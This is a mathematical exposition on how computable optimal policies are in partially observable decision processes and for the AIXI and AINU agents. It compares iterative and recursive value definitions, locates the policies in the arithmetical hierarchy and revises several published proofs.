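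### Why approximation fails without discounting

Without discounting, the agent can turn a tiny advantage into a large one. Suppose it can test words on a hidden automaton as often as it likes and decides when a round of tests ends. The agent wins if the automaton accepted every word in the round and loses if it rejected every word. If the results were mixed or there were no tests, a new round begins. The environment only needs to record whether the results in the current round are all acceptances, all rejections or mixed, so it has finitely many states.

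If some word has an acceptance probability of 0.6, the agent can test it 20 times per round. Winning is then about 3,300 times as likely as losing ((0.6/0.4)^20), so the agent eventually wins with probability 0.9997. Longer rounds bring this probability as close to 1 as we like, and the same method works for any acceptance probability above 1/2. If no word has an acceptance probability above 1/2, losing is at least as likely as winning in every round, so the agent's overall chance of winning is at most 1/2.

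Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it wins and 0 otherwise. The supremum of the average reward is 1 if there is a good word and at most 1/2 if there isn't, so an algorithm that approximated this supremum to within 0.2 would solve the undecidable problem. For the same reason, it is undecidable whether an automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1, which is the "value 1 problem" mentioned in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013).

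Undiscounted total reward fails in the same way if winning brings a single reward of 1. The total then never exceeds 1, so infinite totals do not cause the failure. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) makes a similar point about planning to reach a goal, which is also an undiscounted problem with a bounded total. The argument does not work with discounting because a win in the example takes about 27,000 rounds on average, and a reward that late is discounted to almost nothing.

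For expected reward in finite POMDPs, the results are:

| Criterion | Can an algorithm decide whether the value is above q? | Can an algorithm approximate the value to any given accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | yes | yes |
| Discounted, infinite horizon | no | yes |
| Undiscounted total, infinite horizon | no | no |
| Long-run average | no | no |

### Long-run average reward since 2019

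The best long-run average is still limit computable. In *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) proved that for every ε > 0, some policy with finite memory comes within ε of it. A program can go through all such policies, compute the average reward of each, and keep the highest so far, and these estimates converge to the best average from below. In the testing example, the search eventually finds a good word if there is one and otherwise runs forever.

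Some long-run goals require infinite memory. Parity objectives depend on which states the agent visits infinitely often. For some of them, a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1, while every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether some policy has a positive chance of success is Σ_2-complete, even if the agent sees no signals. That is one level above the approximation problem for average reward, which they show is Σ_1-complete.

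Later work studies classes of POMDPs in which approximation is possible. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that see no signals, in environments where the effect of the starting state fades whatever the agent does. A finite Markov decision process with visible states can then approximate the agent's changing beliefs, so the best average reward can be approximated to any accuracy.

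The exact threshold question remains undecidable even there. In the proof, each letter gives a reward of 1/2 and has a small probability λ of sending the automaton to a neutral state. The agent can restart at any time, for a reward of 1 from an accepting state, 0 from a rejecting state and 1/2 from the neutral state. Some policy then averages more than 1/2 exactly when the original automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. For example, if λ = 0.1 and the original automaton accepts a three-letter word with probability 0.6, restarting after each reading of the word gives an average reward of about 0.518 per step.

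Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, drop the requirement that the starting state becomes irrelevant. They assume instead that whenever the environment enters a state, the signal has a positive probability of identifying it. Their algorithm first estimates the best average the agent can secure from each identified state by staying within a set of situations it never has to leave. It then replaces the rest of the future with a bet. For example, an agent that can secure an average of 0.7 from an identified state may commit to that state and win with probability 0.7. This reduces the problem to maximising the chance of reaching a winning state, which an existing algorithm for this class can approximate.

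The whole procedure takes exponential time. Asadi and colleagues also proved that the problem is EXPTIME-hard for any fixed error below 1/2, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in all cases.

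## AIXI with a fixed lifetime and with discounting

AIXI does not know its environment, so it plans with the mixture ξ, whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. How incomputable this makes AIXI depends on whether the agent has a fixed lifetime or discounts an infinite future, and on how its value accounts for histories that end. Neither choice affects AIMU's level of computability.

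### Counting only histories that never end

Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends expectimax to an infinite future in the most direct way. It builds the tree to depth m, adds up the rewards along each branch, weights that total by the probability of the whole branch, and lets m grow. Leike and Hutter call the result the iterative value. For a policy π after a history h that leads up to step t, it is

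W^π_ν(h) = (1/Γ_t) · lim_{m→∞} Σ ν(e_t…e_m | h, a_t…a_m) · (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m)

The sum runs over all percept sequences from step t to step m, and π chooses the actions.

If ν is a probability measure, every history continues to every depth, and this is the same value as before. Under a semimeasure, some histories end. A history whose last percept arrives at step 50 contributes to the sum for every m up to 50 but not for larger m. In the limit, only histories that never end count, so the agent gets no credit for the rewards it received in a history that ended.

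We can see the effect in Wyeth and Hutter's example with the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Suppose the agent takes action 2 at step n and action 1 at every other step.

| Step n at which the agent takes action 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if every reward received counts | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9995 | 1 |
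| Iterative value | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5005 | 1 |

If every reward counts, a late risk hardly matters because the agent has little left to lose. Under the iterative value, a late risk is worse than an early one because half of the time the agent also loses everything it has earned.

Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever, but ordinary conditioning would divide by the probability of survival. Taking the risk at step 1 would then be worth 1.5 and would look better than playing safe. The iterative value doesn't divide by that probability, so it makes the agent too cautious about late risks rather than reckless. If every reward is 1, the iterative value is the probability that the interaction never ends.

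### Why there is still a best policy

Policies that take the risk at later and later steps converge to the policy that never takes it. Their iterative values approach 0.5, but the limit policy has value 1. The iterative value is therefore not continuous, and the existence proof for discounted reward does not apply. This jump does not prevent an optimal policy from existing, because it goes upwards. As with rewards that are never positive, existence only requires that the value cannot drop in the limit.

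F_m(π) denotes the sum in the definition, before the limit. It can rise or fall as m grows, because a deeper tree adds rewards but also loses histories. G_m(π) is the same sum with the remaining weight Γ_{m+1} added inside the bracket, as if every later reward were 1. In the next example, the agent has no choices, the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, and the percepts stop after step 3 with probability one half.

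| m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.333 |
| G_m | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.336 | 0.333 |

F_m rises and falls, but G_m never rises. This holds in general if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it leads to an optimal policy:

1. Going from m to m + 1 replaces an assumed reward of 1 with the actual reward, which is at most 1. It also replaces the probability of each history with the total probability of its continuations, which is no larger. Neither change can raise the sum, because the bracket is never negative.
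2. G_m and F_m differ by at most Γ_{m+1}, which shrinks to zero. G_m falls and stays above zero, so it converges. F_m therefore converges to the same number, and the limit in the definition exists.
3. G_m depends only on what the policy does up to step m, so it is continuous.
4. For each m, finitely many policies differ before step m + 1, so some policy π_m has the highest G_m. These maxima fall towards a limit L as m grows. By compactness, some subsequence of the π_m converges to a policy π.
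5. Fix any n. For m ≥ n, G_n(π_m) ≥ G_m(π_m) ≥ L. Some π_m with m ≥ n agrees with π for the first n steps, so G_n(π) ≥ L as well. Since n was arbitrary, the limit of G_n(π) is at least L, and no policy can exceed L.

So π is optimal from h. The argument also shows that we can take the maximum over policies first and the limit over m afterwards, as the calculation of the levels below requires. Leike and Hutter justify this exchange by citing Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem. The proof of that theorem relies on continuity, so it doesn't cover the iterative value, but the exchange is still valid.

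Step 1 fails if rewards can be negative, and then there may be no optimum. Suppose that every reward is −1 and the agent has one chance to end the interaction. If it tries at step t, the interaction ends with probability 1 − 1/(t + 1) and otherwise continues forever. Only histories that continue forever contribute to the iterative value, so trying at step t has value −1/(t + 1). Trying one step later is always better, but never trying has value −1, so no policy is optimal.

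### An agent that drops its plans

The proof gives a policy that is optimal from one chosen history. For ordinary discounted reward, we could build one that was optimal from every history. Under the iterative value there may be no such policy, even with rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent has a lifetime of two steps. It receives a reward of 1 at step 1 whatever it does. At step 2, the safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends the interaction without a percept.

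| Choice at step 2 | Total, seen from step 1 | Total, seen from step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | 0 |
| risky | 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8 | 0.4 |

At step 1 the agent plans to play safe, because if the environment ended, the agent would lose the reward it is about to receive. At step 2 that reward is in the past and no longer counts in the sum, so the agent takes the risk. The same reversal happens with discounting if the environment continues forever after step 2 but gives no more reward. Inconsistent discount weights also make an agent drop its plans, but here the weights are consistent and the missing probability causes the reversal. If the value at step 2 also included past rewards, the agent would keep to its plan.

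An optimal policy must be optimal at every history, so the iterative version of AINU does not exist for some semimeasures. Leike and Hutter's proofs about its level use a weaker rule that always works. At each history, the agent takes an action a with the highest W*(ha), the best iterative value available after taking a. It replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. Hutter's one-line definition of AIXI does the same, since at step k it adds up only the rewards from step k onward. The ε-optimal version must likewise be read as taking, at every history, an action whose W*(ha) is within ε of the highest. The levels below are correct for these replanning agents.

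### A fixed lifetime

With a lifetime of m steps, the sum stops at depth m and there is no limit to take. The sum has to stop there, because if we kept the limit and only set the weights after step m to zero, the value would still leave out every history that ended after step m, even though rewards no longer count by then.

The highest value after h is a ratio F/D. F is the result of expectimax to depth m, with ν(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) as the weight on each branch. D is Γ_t times the probability of h, which we take to be positive, as it always is for ξ. A program can approximate every probability from below. Rewards are never negative, so sums and maxima of rising estimates also rise, and the program can approximate both F and D from below. Call the estimates after k rounds of computing F_k and D_k. For a positive rational number q:

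- The value is above q exactly when ∃k, j ∀ℓ: F_k > q·D_ℓ + 1/j.
- The value is below q exactly when ∃ℓ, j ∀k: q·D_ℓ > F_k + 1/j.

The first line holds when some estimate of F is so large that the rising estimates of D never catch up. The second line reverses the roles of F and D. The margin 1/j rules out equality in the limit. Both conditions have the form ∃∀, so both are Σ_2 and the value is Δ_2. By the conversion rules, the optimal policy is Δ_3 and an ε-optimal one is Δ_2.

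### Discounting an infinite future

With discounting, m is no longer given. Let G(m) be the highest G_m that any policy can reach from h, multiplied by the probability of h so that it matches D. G(m) falls towards the numerator of the value as m grows, but for each m, a program can approximate G(m) from below by estimates G_k(m), provided it can approximate the discount weights from below.

Because G(m) only falls, the value is below q exactly when G(m) is below q·D for some m. Writing out that comparison as before gives

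value < q exactly when ∃m, ℓ, j ∀k: q·D_ℓ > G_k(m) + 1/j

which is Σ_2. The opposite condition is

value ≥ q exactly when ∀m, ℓ, j ∃k: q·D_ℓ ≤ G_k(m) + 1/j

which is Π_2. In this sense the iterative value is Π_2. It has the same form as the question about the server: for every depth m, there must be a stage of the computation at which enough probability has reached that depth. The prior M̄, which counts only programs that print forever, is Π_2 for the same reason.

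The conversion rules also require the level of "above q". The value is above q exactly when it is at least p for some rational p > q. "At least p" is a Π_2 condition, and putting ∃ in front of it makes "above q" Σ_3. "Below q" is Σ_2 and so also Σ_3. The value is therefore Δ_3, one level higher than with a fixed lifetime. The policies are also one level higher, Δ_4 for the optimal one and Δ_3 for an ε-optimal one.

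Leike and Hutter reach the same levels by working with F_m directly. In 2015, they argued that the limit of F_m is above a number c exactly when, for every m_0, some later F_m is above c. This fails for a sequence such as c + 1/m, which stays above c but converges to it. Leike's 2016 thesis repeats the argument. In the journal version, Leike and Hutter thank Manlio Valenti for finding a problem in the proof and start from "below q" instead. One of the new intermediate steps has the same flaw in the other direction, since c − 1/m stays below c but converges to it. Their final formula is still right as long as the estimates of D stay strictly below D, which is easy to arrange.

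### The levels

For each agent, the table gives an upper bound and the strongest known hardness result. A policy is Σ_n-hard if a program can translate every Σ_n question into a question about which action the policy takes, and likewise for Π_n.

| Agent | Horizon | Optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AINU | fixed lifetime | Δ_3, Π_2-hard | Δ_2, Σ_1-hard |
| AINU | discounted | Δ_4, Σ_3-hard | Δ_3, Π_2-hard |
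| AIXI | fixed lifetime | Δ_3, Σ_1-hard | Δ_2, Σ_1-hard |
| AIXI | discounted | Δ_4, Π_2-hard | Δ_3, Π_2-hard |

The upper bounds for AINU hold in every lower semicomputable environment. The hardness results for AINU hold for particular environments, and those for AIXI hold for particular universal machines.

The 2015 paper and the journal version give the same levels but present them differently. The 2015 paper lists fixed lifetimes and discounting separately. The journal version tabulates only the discounted agents under the iterative value, with a remark that a fixed lifetime gives the same results as its preferred definition of value. It also swaps the letters V and W, so the iterative value is V in the 2015 paper and W in the journal version.

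Hutter wrote in 2012 that fixing a lifetime makes AIXI's actions limit computable. The upper bound for the exactly optimal agent is only Δ_3, which is too weak to support this. The hardness result doesn't refute it either, since a Σ_1-hard policy can still be limit computable. Leike and Hutter did establish that the values and an ε-optimal choice of action are limit computable.

### Running a program for a long time

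Suppose we have an ordinary computer, as much time as we like, and one history for which we want AIXI's action.

With a fixed lifetime, the computer can keep improving its estimates of the probabilities, repeat the expectimax calculation and report the action with the highest estimated value. The estimated values converge. Since there are finitely many actions, the value of every suboptimal action is below the best value by at least some fixed amount, so the computer eventually stops reporting suboptimal actions. If two actions tie for the best, the computer may switch between them forever.

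This is the only obstacle to exact optimality here, and it doesn't reduce the reward, because every action the computer reports from that point on is optimal. The Δ_3 bound comes from the stricter requirement that the answers settle on a single action. As before, we never know when the computer has reached that point.

With discounting, this procedure can fail even if we accept an error of 1/4. Suppose the agent has seen a server's code and chooses between two actions. Going left gives a reward of 1/2 at every step forever. Going right gives a reward of 1 at every step, but each percept arrives only once the server has answered its next request. If the server ever fails to answer a request, the interaction ends there. The iterative value of going right is 1 if the server answers every request and 0 otherwise.

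For an agent with 1,000 steps left, the computer first outputs "left" and switches to "right" once the server has answered the first 1,000 requests, so it changes its output at most once. For the discounted agent, it would have to determine whether the server answers every request, and no program can produce guesses that eventually become and stay correct for every server.

Discounting makes late rewards unimportant, but it does not prevent a late ending from cancelling the early rewards. Even with γ = 0.9, the value of going right drops from 1 to 0 if the server does not answer request number 10^100. An effective horizon only limits how much the agent can gain or lose in late rewards.

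We can also describe the levels by how many limits we have to take, one inside another:

- **Δ_2** needs one limit. We let the computing time k grow, and the answers settle.
- **Δ_3** needs two. For each depth m we have to wait until the answers settle in k, and only then can we see where those settled answers go as m grows. An ordinary computer never finishes the first wait, so it has nothing reliable to pass on to the second. A computer with a halting oracle could skip the first wait and would then be in the position of an ordinary computer facing a Δ_2 problem.
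- **Δ_4** needs three. The third limit settles ties for the discounted agent. A halting oracle is not enough to make its answers settle in general, though it could still eliminate every action that is not optimal.

Increasing m and k together does not avoid the two limits. The computer treats slow programs as if they had stopped if m grows too fast, and counts programs that will stop soon after depth m if m grows too slowly. The right rate depends on how long programs take to print their next percept, and no computable schedule is slow enough for all of them.

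A designer could instead stop the sum at a fixed depth, such as the effective horizon, and keep the discount weights up to that point. The value is then Δ_2 again if the cut-off is computable. But this does not approximate the iterative value, because it gives full credit to histories that end just after the cut-off and none to histories that end one step before it. The agent's choice can therefore depend on the exact cut-off. This is a sharper form of what Hutter called the horizon problem, because the choice of lifetime determines which histories lose all their earlier reward by ending too soon, as well as which rewards the agent should care about.

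## Why AIXI's levels cannot be lowered much

An upper bound such as Δ_3 shows only that a policy is no harder to compute than that level, and a better method might lower the bound. Leike and Hutter therefore also proved lower bounds, by constructing environments in which an agent could act optimally only by solving a problem that no program can solve.

### No version of AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is incomputable for every universal machine, both with discounting and with a fixed lifetime. For the discounted case, suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy.

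1. Let μ be an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. It pays 0 as long as every action matches the program's output, and 1 at every step from the first mismatch onward. The observation is always the same. Since μ is computable, it has some positive weight w in the mixture.
2. AIXI receives only zeros in μ. Let P_t be the probability that ξ gives to t zeros in a row, given AIXI's actions. P_t never rises, and it never falls below w, because μ predicts every zero with certainty. It therefore converges to some P > 0. After t zeros, the probability that anything other than zeros forever will follow is 1 − P/P_t, which shrinks to zero. AIXI's own policy can earn reward only in that case, so its value shrinks to zero too.
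3. After t zeros, the posterior weight of μ is w/P_t, which is at least w. Deviating in μ earns 1 at every step from then on, so the mixture gives deviation a value of at least w.
4. At some point the value of AIXI's own policy falls below w. The policy is then not optimal, which is a contradiction.

If w is 2^(−20), for example, AIXI would eventually expect less than 2^(−20) from its policy, although deviating would be worth at least that much. Lattimore and Hutter used almost the same environment to show that computable agents perform badly. Here the policy is suboptimal under AIXI's own beliefs, however it breaks ties.

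The argument also holds for the iterative value. Under that definition, AIXI may abandon its plans because rewards it has already received stop counting, but it never receives any rewards in μ.

For a fixed lifetime m, Leike and Hutter find the step t first and then choose m larger than t. This is circular because the policy, and therefore the history up to step t, depends on m. We can repair the proof with an agent that acts at every step t as AIXI with lifetime t, and so considers only the next reward. A program that computed AIXI for all lifetimes would also compute this agent. In the environment built against it, the expected next reward of its own action shrinks to zero, while that of any other action stays at or above w. This contradicts the agent's definition, which requires it to take the action with the highest expected next reward.

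Incomputability also limits what AIXI can believe. No environment in its mixture can contain a second AIXI as another player, because that environment would have to produce AIXI's actions, and none of them can. Cole Wyeth's post *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* gives this as one reason to study AIXI's computability, which affects how AIXI reasons about copies of itself.

### Questions built into an environment

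To prove more than incomputability, Leike and Hutter make the agent's action depend on the answer to a hard question. In their environment for AINU, each observation is 1 or 0 with equal probability until the first 0 appears. The sequence 1^n 0, which is n ones followed by a 0, stands for question n. After the 0, the agent takes action α or β, and its later actions make no difference.

The environment is a mixture of components numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The earlier examples with servers can serve as the questions:

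| | Discounted, iterative value | Fixed lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Question n | Does some setting make server n answer every request? | Does server n answer every request? |
| Level of the question | Σ_3 | Π_2 |
| Action α in component i | 0 forever | 1 if the server answers request i, otherwise the interaction ends |
| Action β in component i | 1 per step for as long as the server, with setting i, keeps answering | 1 |
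| If the answer is yes | β is better | the actions tie |
| If the answer is no | the actions tie | β is better |

In the discounted case, β has value 1 in component i if setting i makes the server answer every request. Otherwise the interaction ends at some point, and β has value 0. If only setting 3 works, β has value 1/16 in the mixture and α has value 0. If no setting works, both have value 0. With a fixed lifetime, α has value 1, the same as β, if the server answers every request. If the server answers every request except request 5, α has value 1 − 1/64, or about 0.984.

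Suppose the agent takes α whenever the actions tie. Its action after 1^n 0 then reveals the answer to question n. A program can turn any Σ_3 question into a question of the first kind, so discounted AINU is Σ_3-hard in this environment. With a fixed lifetime, AINU is Π_2-hard for the same reason. (When Leike and Hutter introduce these results in 2015, they once write AIMU instead of AINU. Neither bound could hold for AIMU, which is limit computable.)

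These results depend heavily on the rule for ties. In both environments β is never worse than α, so an agent that always takes β is optimal, and a trivial program computes its policy. Determining when the actions tie is hard, and the agent needs to do it only because the rule requires it to take α in a tie. The choice between tied actions does not affect the reward, and Leike and Hutter describe it as irrelevant, but here it determines whether the policy is trivial to compute or Σ_3-hard.

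### Approximately optimal AIXI

The results for AINU don't carry over to ε-optimal policies, because the difference in value between the actions can be as small as the weight of a single component. They also concern environments that Leike and Hutter chose, while AIXI always plans with a universal mixture. For ε-optimal AIXI, Leike and Hutter therefore make the difference large and choose the universal mixture to make the proof work.

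They start from any universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that copies ξ until the observations read 1^n 0. After that, with a fixed lifetime:

- α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step.
- β gives a reward of 1 at every step if program n stops. If it never stops, the interaction ends.

The new mixture is ξ′ = (1/2)ν + (1/8)ξ. It is still universal because it contains every environment in ξ. In effect, it is the mixture for a machine on which ν has a very short program. Since ν copies ξ up to the question, the agent's observations before then do not change their relative weights.

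| | Contribution of ν to α | Contribution of ν to β | Contribution of ξ to each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program n stops | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | between 0 and 1/8 |
| Program n never stops | 1/4 | 0 | between 0 and 1/8 |

At worst, ξ adds 1/8 to the value of the wrong action and nothing to that of the right one. If program n stops, the value of β exceeds that of α by at least 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. If it never stops, the value of α exceeds that of β by at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. With ε = 1/9, the wrong action loses more than ε in value, so every ε-optimal policy takes β exactly when program n stops. Any such policy can therefore be used to decide every Σ_1 question, however it breaks ties.

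The true gap is larger. Dividing the weights 1/2 and 1/8 by their total, 5/8, gives posterior weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the right action is ahead by at least 0.8 × 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.2. As ν's share approaches 1, the gap approaches 1/2. So for any ε below 1/2, there is a universal machine for which every ε-optimal AIXI is Σ_1-hard.

With discounting, ν offers the same choice as before, between a sure reward of 1/2 per step and a reward of 1 per step for as long as server n keeps answering requests. The same numbers apply under the iterative value, so every ε-optimal policy now decides a Π_2 question. For this machine, discounted AIXI under the iterative value has no limit computable approximation at ε = 1/9.

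### The choice of universal machine

Leike and Hutter point out that their incomputability proof for exactly optimal AIXI holds for every universal machine, whereas the stronger results for ε-optimal AIXI depend on a particular one. On a machine that gives ν a weight of 2^(−100), the answer to question n changes an action's value by only about 10^(−30), so an agent with ε = 1/9 can ignore the question.

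Results for one machine don't automatically hold for another. For Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictions, changing the machine changes the bounds only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that nobody has found a similar invariance theorem for AIXI. A constant factor in the weights can change which action is best at a given history.

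The incomputability proof doesn't show whether ε-optimal policies are computable either. If the shortest program for a policy has 1,000 bits, the environment built against it may have a weight of only about 10^(−301), and the proof doesn't show that the policy falls short of the optimum by more than that.

A variation of the proof gives a bound that does not depend on the policy. Take an environment that first shows the agent the text of a program, chosen by coin flips. It then pays 0 while the agent does what that program prescribes, and 1 forever once the agent deviates. Consider a computable policy and a history in which the text is the shortest program for that same policy. To stop other environments from reading the text off the agent's actions, let the agent take the same action at every step while the text appears. (An ε-optimal policy has to do well after every history, so we may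 choose this one.)

The text of a shortest program is incompressible, so ξ gives it a probability at most a constant factor higher than the coin flips do. The environment therefore keeps at least some share δ of the posterior weight, where δ depends on the machine but not on the policy. By the earlier argument, the policy's value shrinks to zero as the zeros continue, while deviating stays worth at least δ. So for every universal machine there is some δ > 0 such that no computable policy is ε-optimal for any ε below δ. This result is weaker than Σ_1-hardness, and δ may be tiny.

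### The gap for exactly optimal AIXI

For exactly optimal AIXI, the published upper and lower bounds are one level apart, both with a fixed lifetime and with discounting. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* refers to "serious gaps" and lists AIXI's exact level as an open question. Nobody seems to have published tighter bounds since. Wyeth and Hutter proved in 2025 that some value functions are lower semicomputable, but they say this does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI.

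Leike and Hutter attribute the gap to ties. They ask whether some universal mixture produces only finitely many ties under the iterative value. If so, a program could store those ties in a table, and the upper bound for that mixture would drop from Δ_4 to Δ_3. They also ask whether some mixture produces infinitely many ties, which they expect would raise the lower bound.

Infinitely many ties are easy to produce, but they don't by themselves make the policy harder to compute. For example, if we mix ξ in equal parts with a copy of ξ in which α and β swap effects for the single action after the first 0, the two actions tie after every history of the form 1^n 0. Since we know about these ties in advance, the agent can take either action there without computing anything.

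Combining the mirrored copy with ν raises the lower bound. Let the mixture be (1/2)ν + (1/8)ξ + (1/8)ξ_mirror. At the question, ξ and its mirror together contribute the same amount to α as to β. The agent's later actions make no difference in ν, so the agent can choose them to suit the other two environments. Only ν determines which action is better, however small the difference, so we can let ν offer the choices from AINU's environments. If the agent takes α in a tie, exactly optimal AIXI is Π_2-hard with a fixed lifetime and Σ_3-hard with discounting under the iterative value, the same as AINU.

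Like AINU, these bounds depend on the rule for breaking ties. A different choice of ν avoids this dependence for a fixed lifetime. Let question n be about program n, run on input n with access to a halting oracle. Suppose the program prints "left", prints "right" or never stops. The agent goes left or right and receives a reward of 1 with a probability that depends on its choice. We want this probability to be higher for the direction the program prints.

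An ordinary computer has no oracle, but it can run the program on every possible finite list of oracle answers:

1. Suppose the program prints "right" after using a list of k answers. Once every program that the list describes as stopping has stopped, add 2^(−k) to the probability for right.
2. If a program that the list describes as running forever later stops, add 2^(−k) to the probability for left, which cancels the first addition.
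3. If the program prints "left", do the same with the directions swapped.

Only the correct list leaves a difference in the end, and that difference favours the printed direction. Both probabilities can only rise, so the environment is lower semicomputable. They also never exceed 1, because no list that the program uses up is a prefix of another.

Suppose some optimal policy were limit computable. A program with a halting oracle could then compute the policy's choice at every question and print the opposite direction. At the question about that program, the printed direction would be strictly better than the policy's choice, so the policy would not be optimal. The same argument applies to AIXI when the machine's mixture includes the mirrored copy. For such a machine, no exactly optimal AIXI with a fixed lifetime is limit computable, however it breaks ties. So if one program has to work for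 every lifetime, Hutter's 2012 statement that a fixed lifetime makes AIXI's actions limit computable is false for some machines.

The same construction supports a claim in the abstract of Leike and Hutter's journal version, that AIXI is not limit computable. For the definition of value they prefer there, they prove only that exactly optimal AIXI is Σ_1-hard, which does not rule out limit computability. The single reward in this example also counts under that definition, so the claim is true for at least some machines.

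Wyeth also asks in the post whether AIXI is complete for any level, meaning that it belongs to the level and is as hard as everything in it. It cannot be, in the sense of hardness used here. A policy that is Σ_n or Π_n is also Δ_n, so it cannot be as hard as every set in Σ_n or Π_n. For n of 2 or more, a standard diagonal argument shows that Δ_n has no complete set either. For an ordinary universal machine, without a specially added ν, it remains open which oracles would be enough to compute AIXI's policy and which oracles the policy could replace.

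## Redefining value so that a discounted agent can be approximated

The iterative value puts discounted AIXI one level higher than AIXI with a fixed lifetime, because it ignores every reward that the agent received in a history that later ended. It can also make the agent choose badly when nothing is uncertain. In an example from Leike and Hutter, action α pays 1 and then the environment ends. Action β pays a small amount ε, after which the environment continues forever without paying anything more. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and ε = 0.01:

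| Action | Discounted reward received | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 | 0 |
| β | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The agent takes β and receives a hundredth of the reward it could have had. Since ε can be as small as we like, the share it gives up can be arbitrarily close to all of it. Risk aversion can't explain the choice, because the reward for α is certain.

### Counting every reward received

Leike and Hutter's remedy is the recursive value. It applies the Bellman equation to a semimeasure without requiring the probabilities to add up to one:

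V(h) = (1/Γ_t) Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · (γ_t r + Γ_{t+1} V(h a e))

Here a is the action that the policy takes at h. If we substitute the equation into itself over and over, we get

V(h) = (1/Γ_t) Σ_{i≥t} Σ_{e_t…e_i} γ_i r_i · ν(e_t…e_i | h, a_t…a_i)

In the recursive value, the weight on r_i includes only the probability that the interaction lasts until step i, whereas the iterative value counts r_i only if the interaction never ends. In the example, the recursive value of α is 0.5, so the agent takes α.

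The recursive value also makes the agent's plans consistent again. Rewards already received no longer depend on what happens next, so the agent has no reason to protect them at one step and ignore them at the next.

Leike and Hutter decline to discuss whether it is reasonable to believe that an environment might end. They give better computability as their main reason for the new definition. This is a weak reason by itself, because an agent's goal shouldn't depend on which goals are easy to compute. But the example with α and β is an independent reason to prefer the recursive value.

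### Why one limit is enough

Let N(m) be the largest weighted total that any policy can collect from step t to step m, multiplied by the probability of h. Searching one step deeper adds the rewards at step m + 1, which are never negative, and leaves the earlier terms alone. So N(m) never falls as m grows. (The corresponding formula in Leike and Hutter's proof, read literally, counts an early reward once for every continuation. The argument works as intended if we count it once.)

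For each m, a program can approximate N(m) from below. Searching deeper or computing longer never lowers the estimate, so the program can increase both together, and its estimates converge to the limit N. This method failed for the iterative value because a deeper search could also remove probability. The maximum over policies and the limit over m are now both suprema, which can be taken in either order, so we can exchange them without the compactness argument that the iterative value needed.

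The value is N divided by D, where D is again Γ_t times the probability of h. A program can approximate both from below, as with a fixed lifetime, so the value is Δ_2. The conversion rules then give the upper bounds in this table, which hold with a fixed lifetime as well as with discounting:

| Agent | Optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AINU, recursive value | Δ_3, Π_2-hard | Δ_2, Σ_1-hard |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ_3, Σ_1-hard | Δ_2, Σ_1-hard |

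As before, the hardness results hold for particular environments and particular universal machines.

The earlier server example shows how the redefinition removes the difficulty. Going left gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Going right gives a reward of 1 at every step until the server fails to answer a request. With γ = 0.9, going right has a recursive value of 1 − 0.9^n if the server answers n requests and then fails. This is 0.47 for six requests and 0.52 for seven. A computer can therefore report "left" until the server has answered seven requests and "right" from then on, without ever determining whether the server answers every request.

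### Negative rewards and effective horizons

Leike and Hutter's proof needs their assumption that rewards are nonnegative, since a negative reward could make N(m) fall. But the recursive value is Δ_2 for any bounded rewards. A machine with a halting oracle can compute ν and the discount tails to any accuracy, because the oracle can decide whether a rising estimate will ever pass a given number. The machine can then find a step after which little discount weight remains, ignore all later rewards, and run expectimax up to that step.

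This is the method that works for AIMU on an ordinary computer, except that here the oracle supplies the probabilities. It works for the recursive value because two policies that agree up to the effective horizon have nearly the same value, whatever happens later. Under the iterative value, an ending far beyond that horizon can still cancel the early rewards, so the method fails.

### From values to actions

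When two actions tie, a computer that follows the higher estimate may switch between them forever. It can avoid this by keeping its current action until the estimate for another is higher by more than some δ. Once every estimate is within δ/4 of its limit, each further switch raises the true value by more than δ/2. Values lie between 0 and 1, so only finitely many such switches can occur, and the last action reported is within δ of the best.

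The tolerance can also shrink as the agent ages, at any computable rate. With δ = 2^(−i) at step i, the losses from step t onward add up to at most 2^(1−t), which is below 0.001 from step 11. The computer can still choose an action for each history, because δ is positive at every step. Leike and Hutter conclude that settling for ε-optimality is not very restrictive. This is right about expected reward, since the agent's value converges to AIXI's. But the agent may still take different actions from AIXI forever, wherever the difference in value is small enough.

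### Missing probability as ignorance

For an interrupted history, the recursive value counts only the rewards received before the interruption, which fits the interpretation of missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter show that an agent can assign the same value when it doesn't know what follows, even if it doesn't believe the interaction will end.

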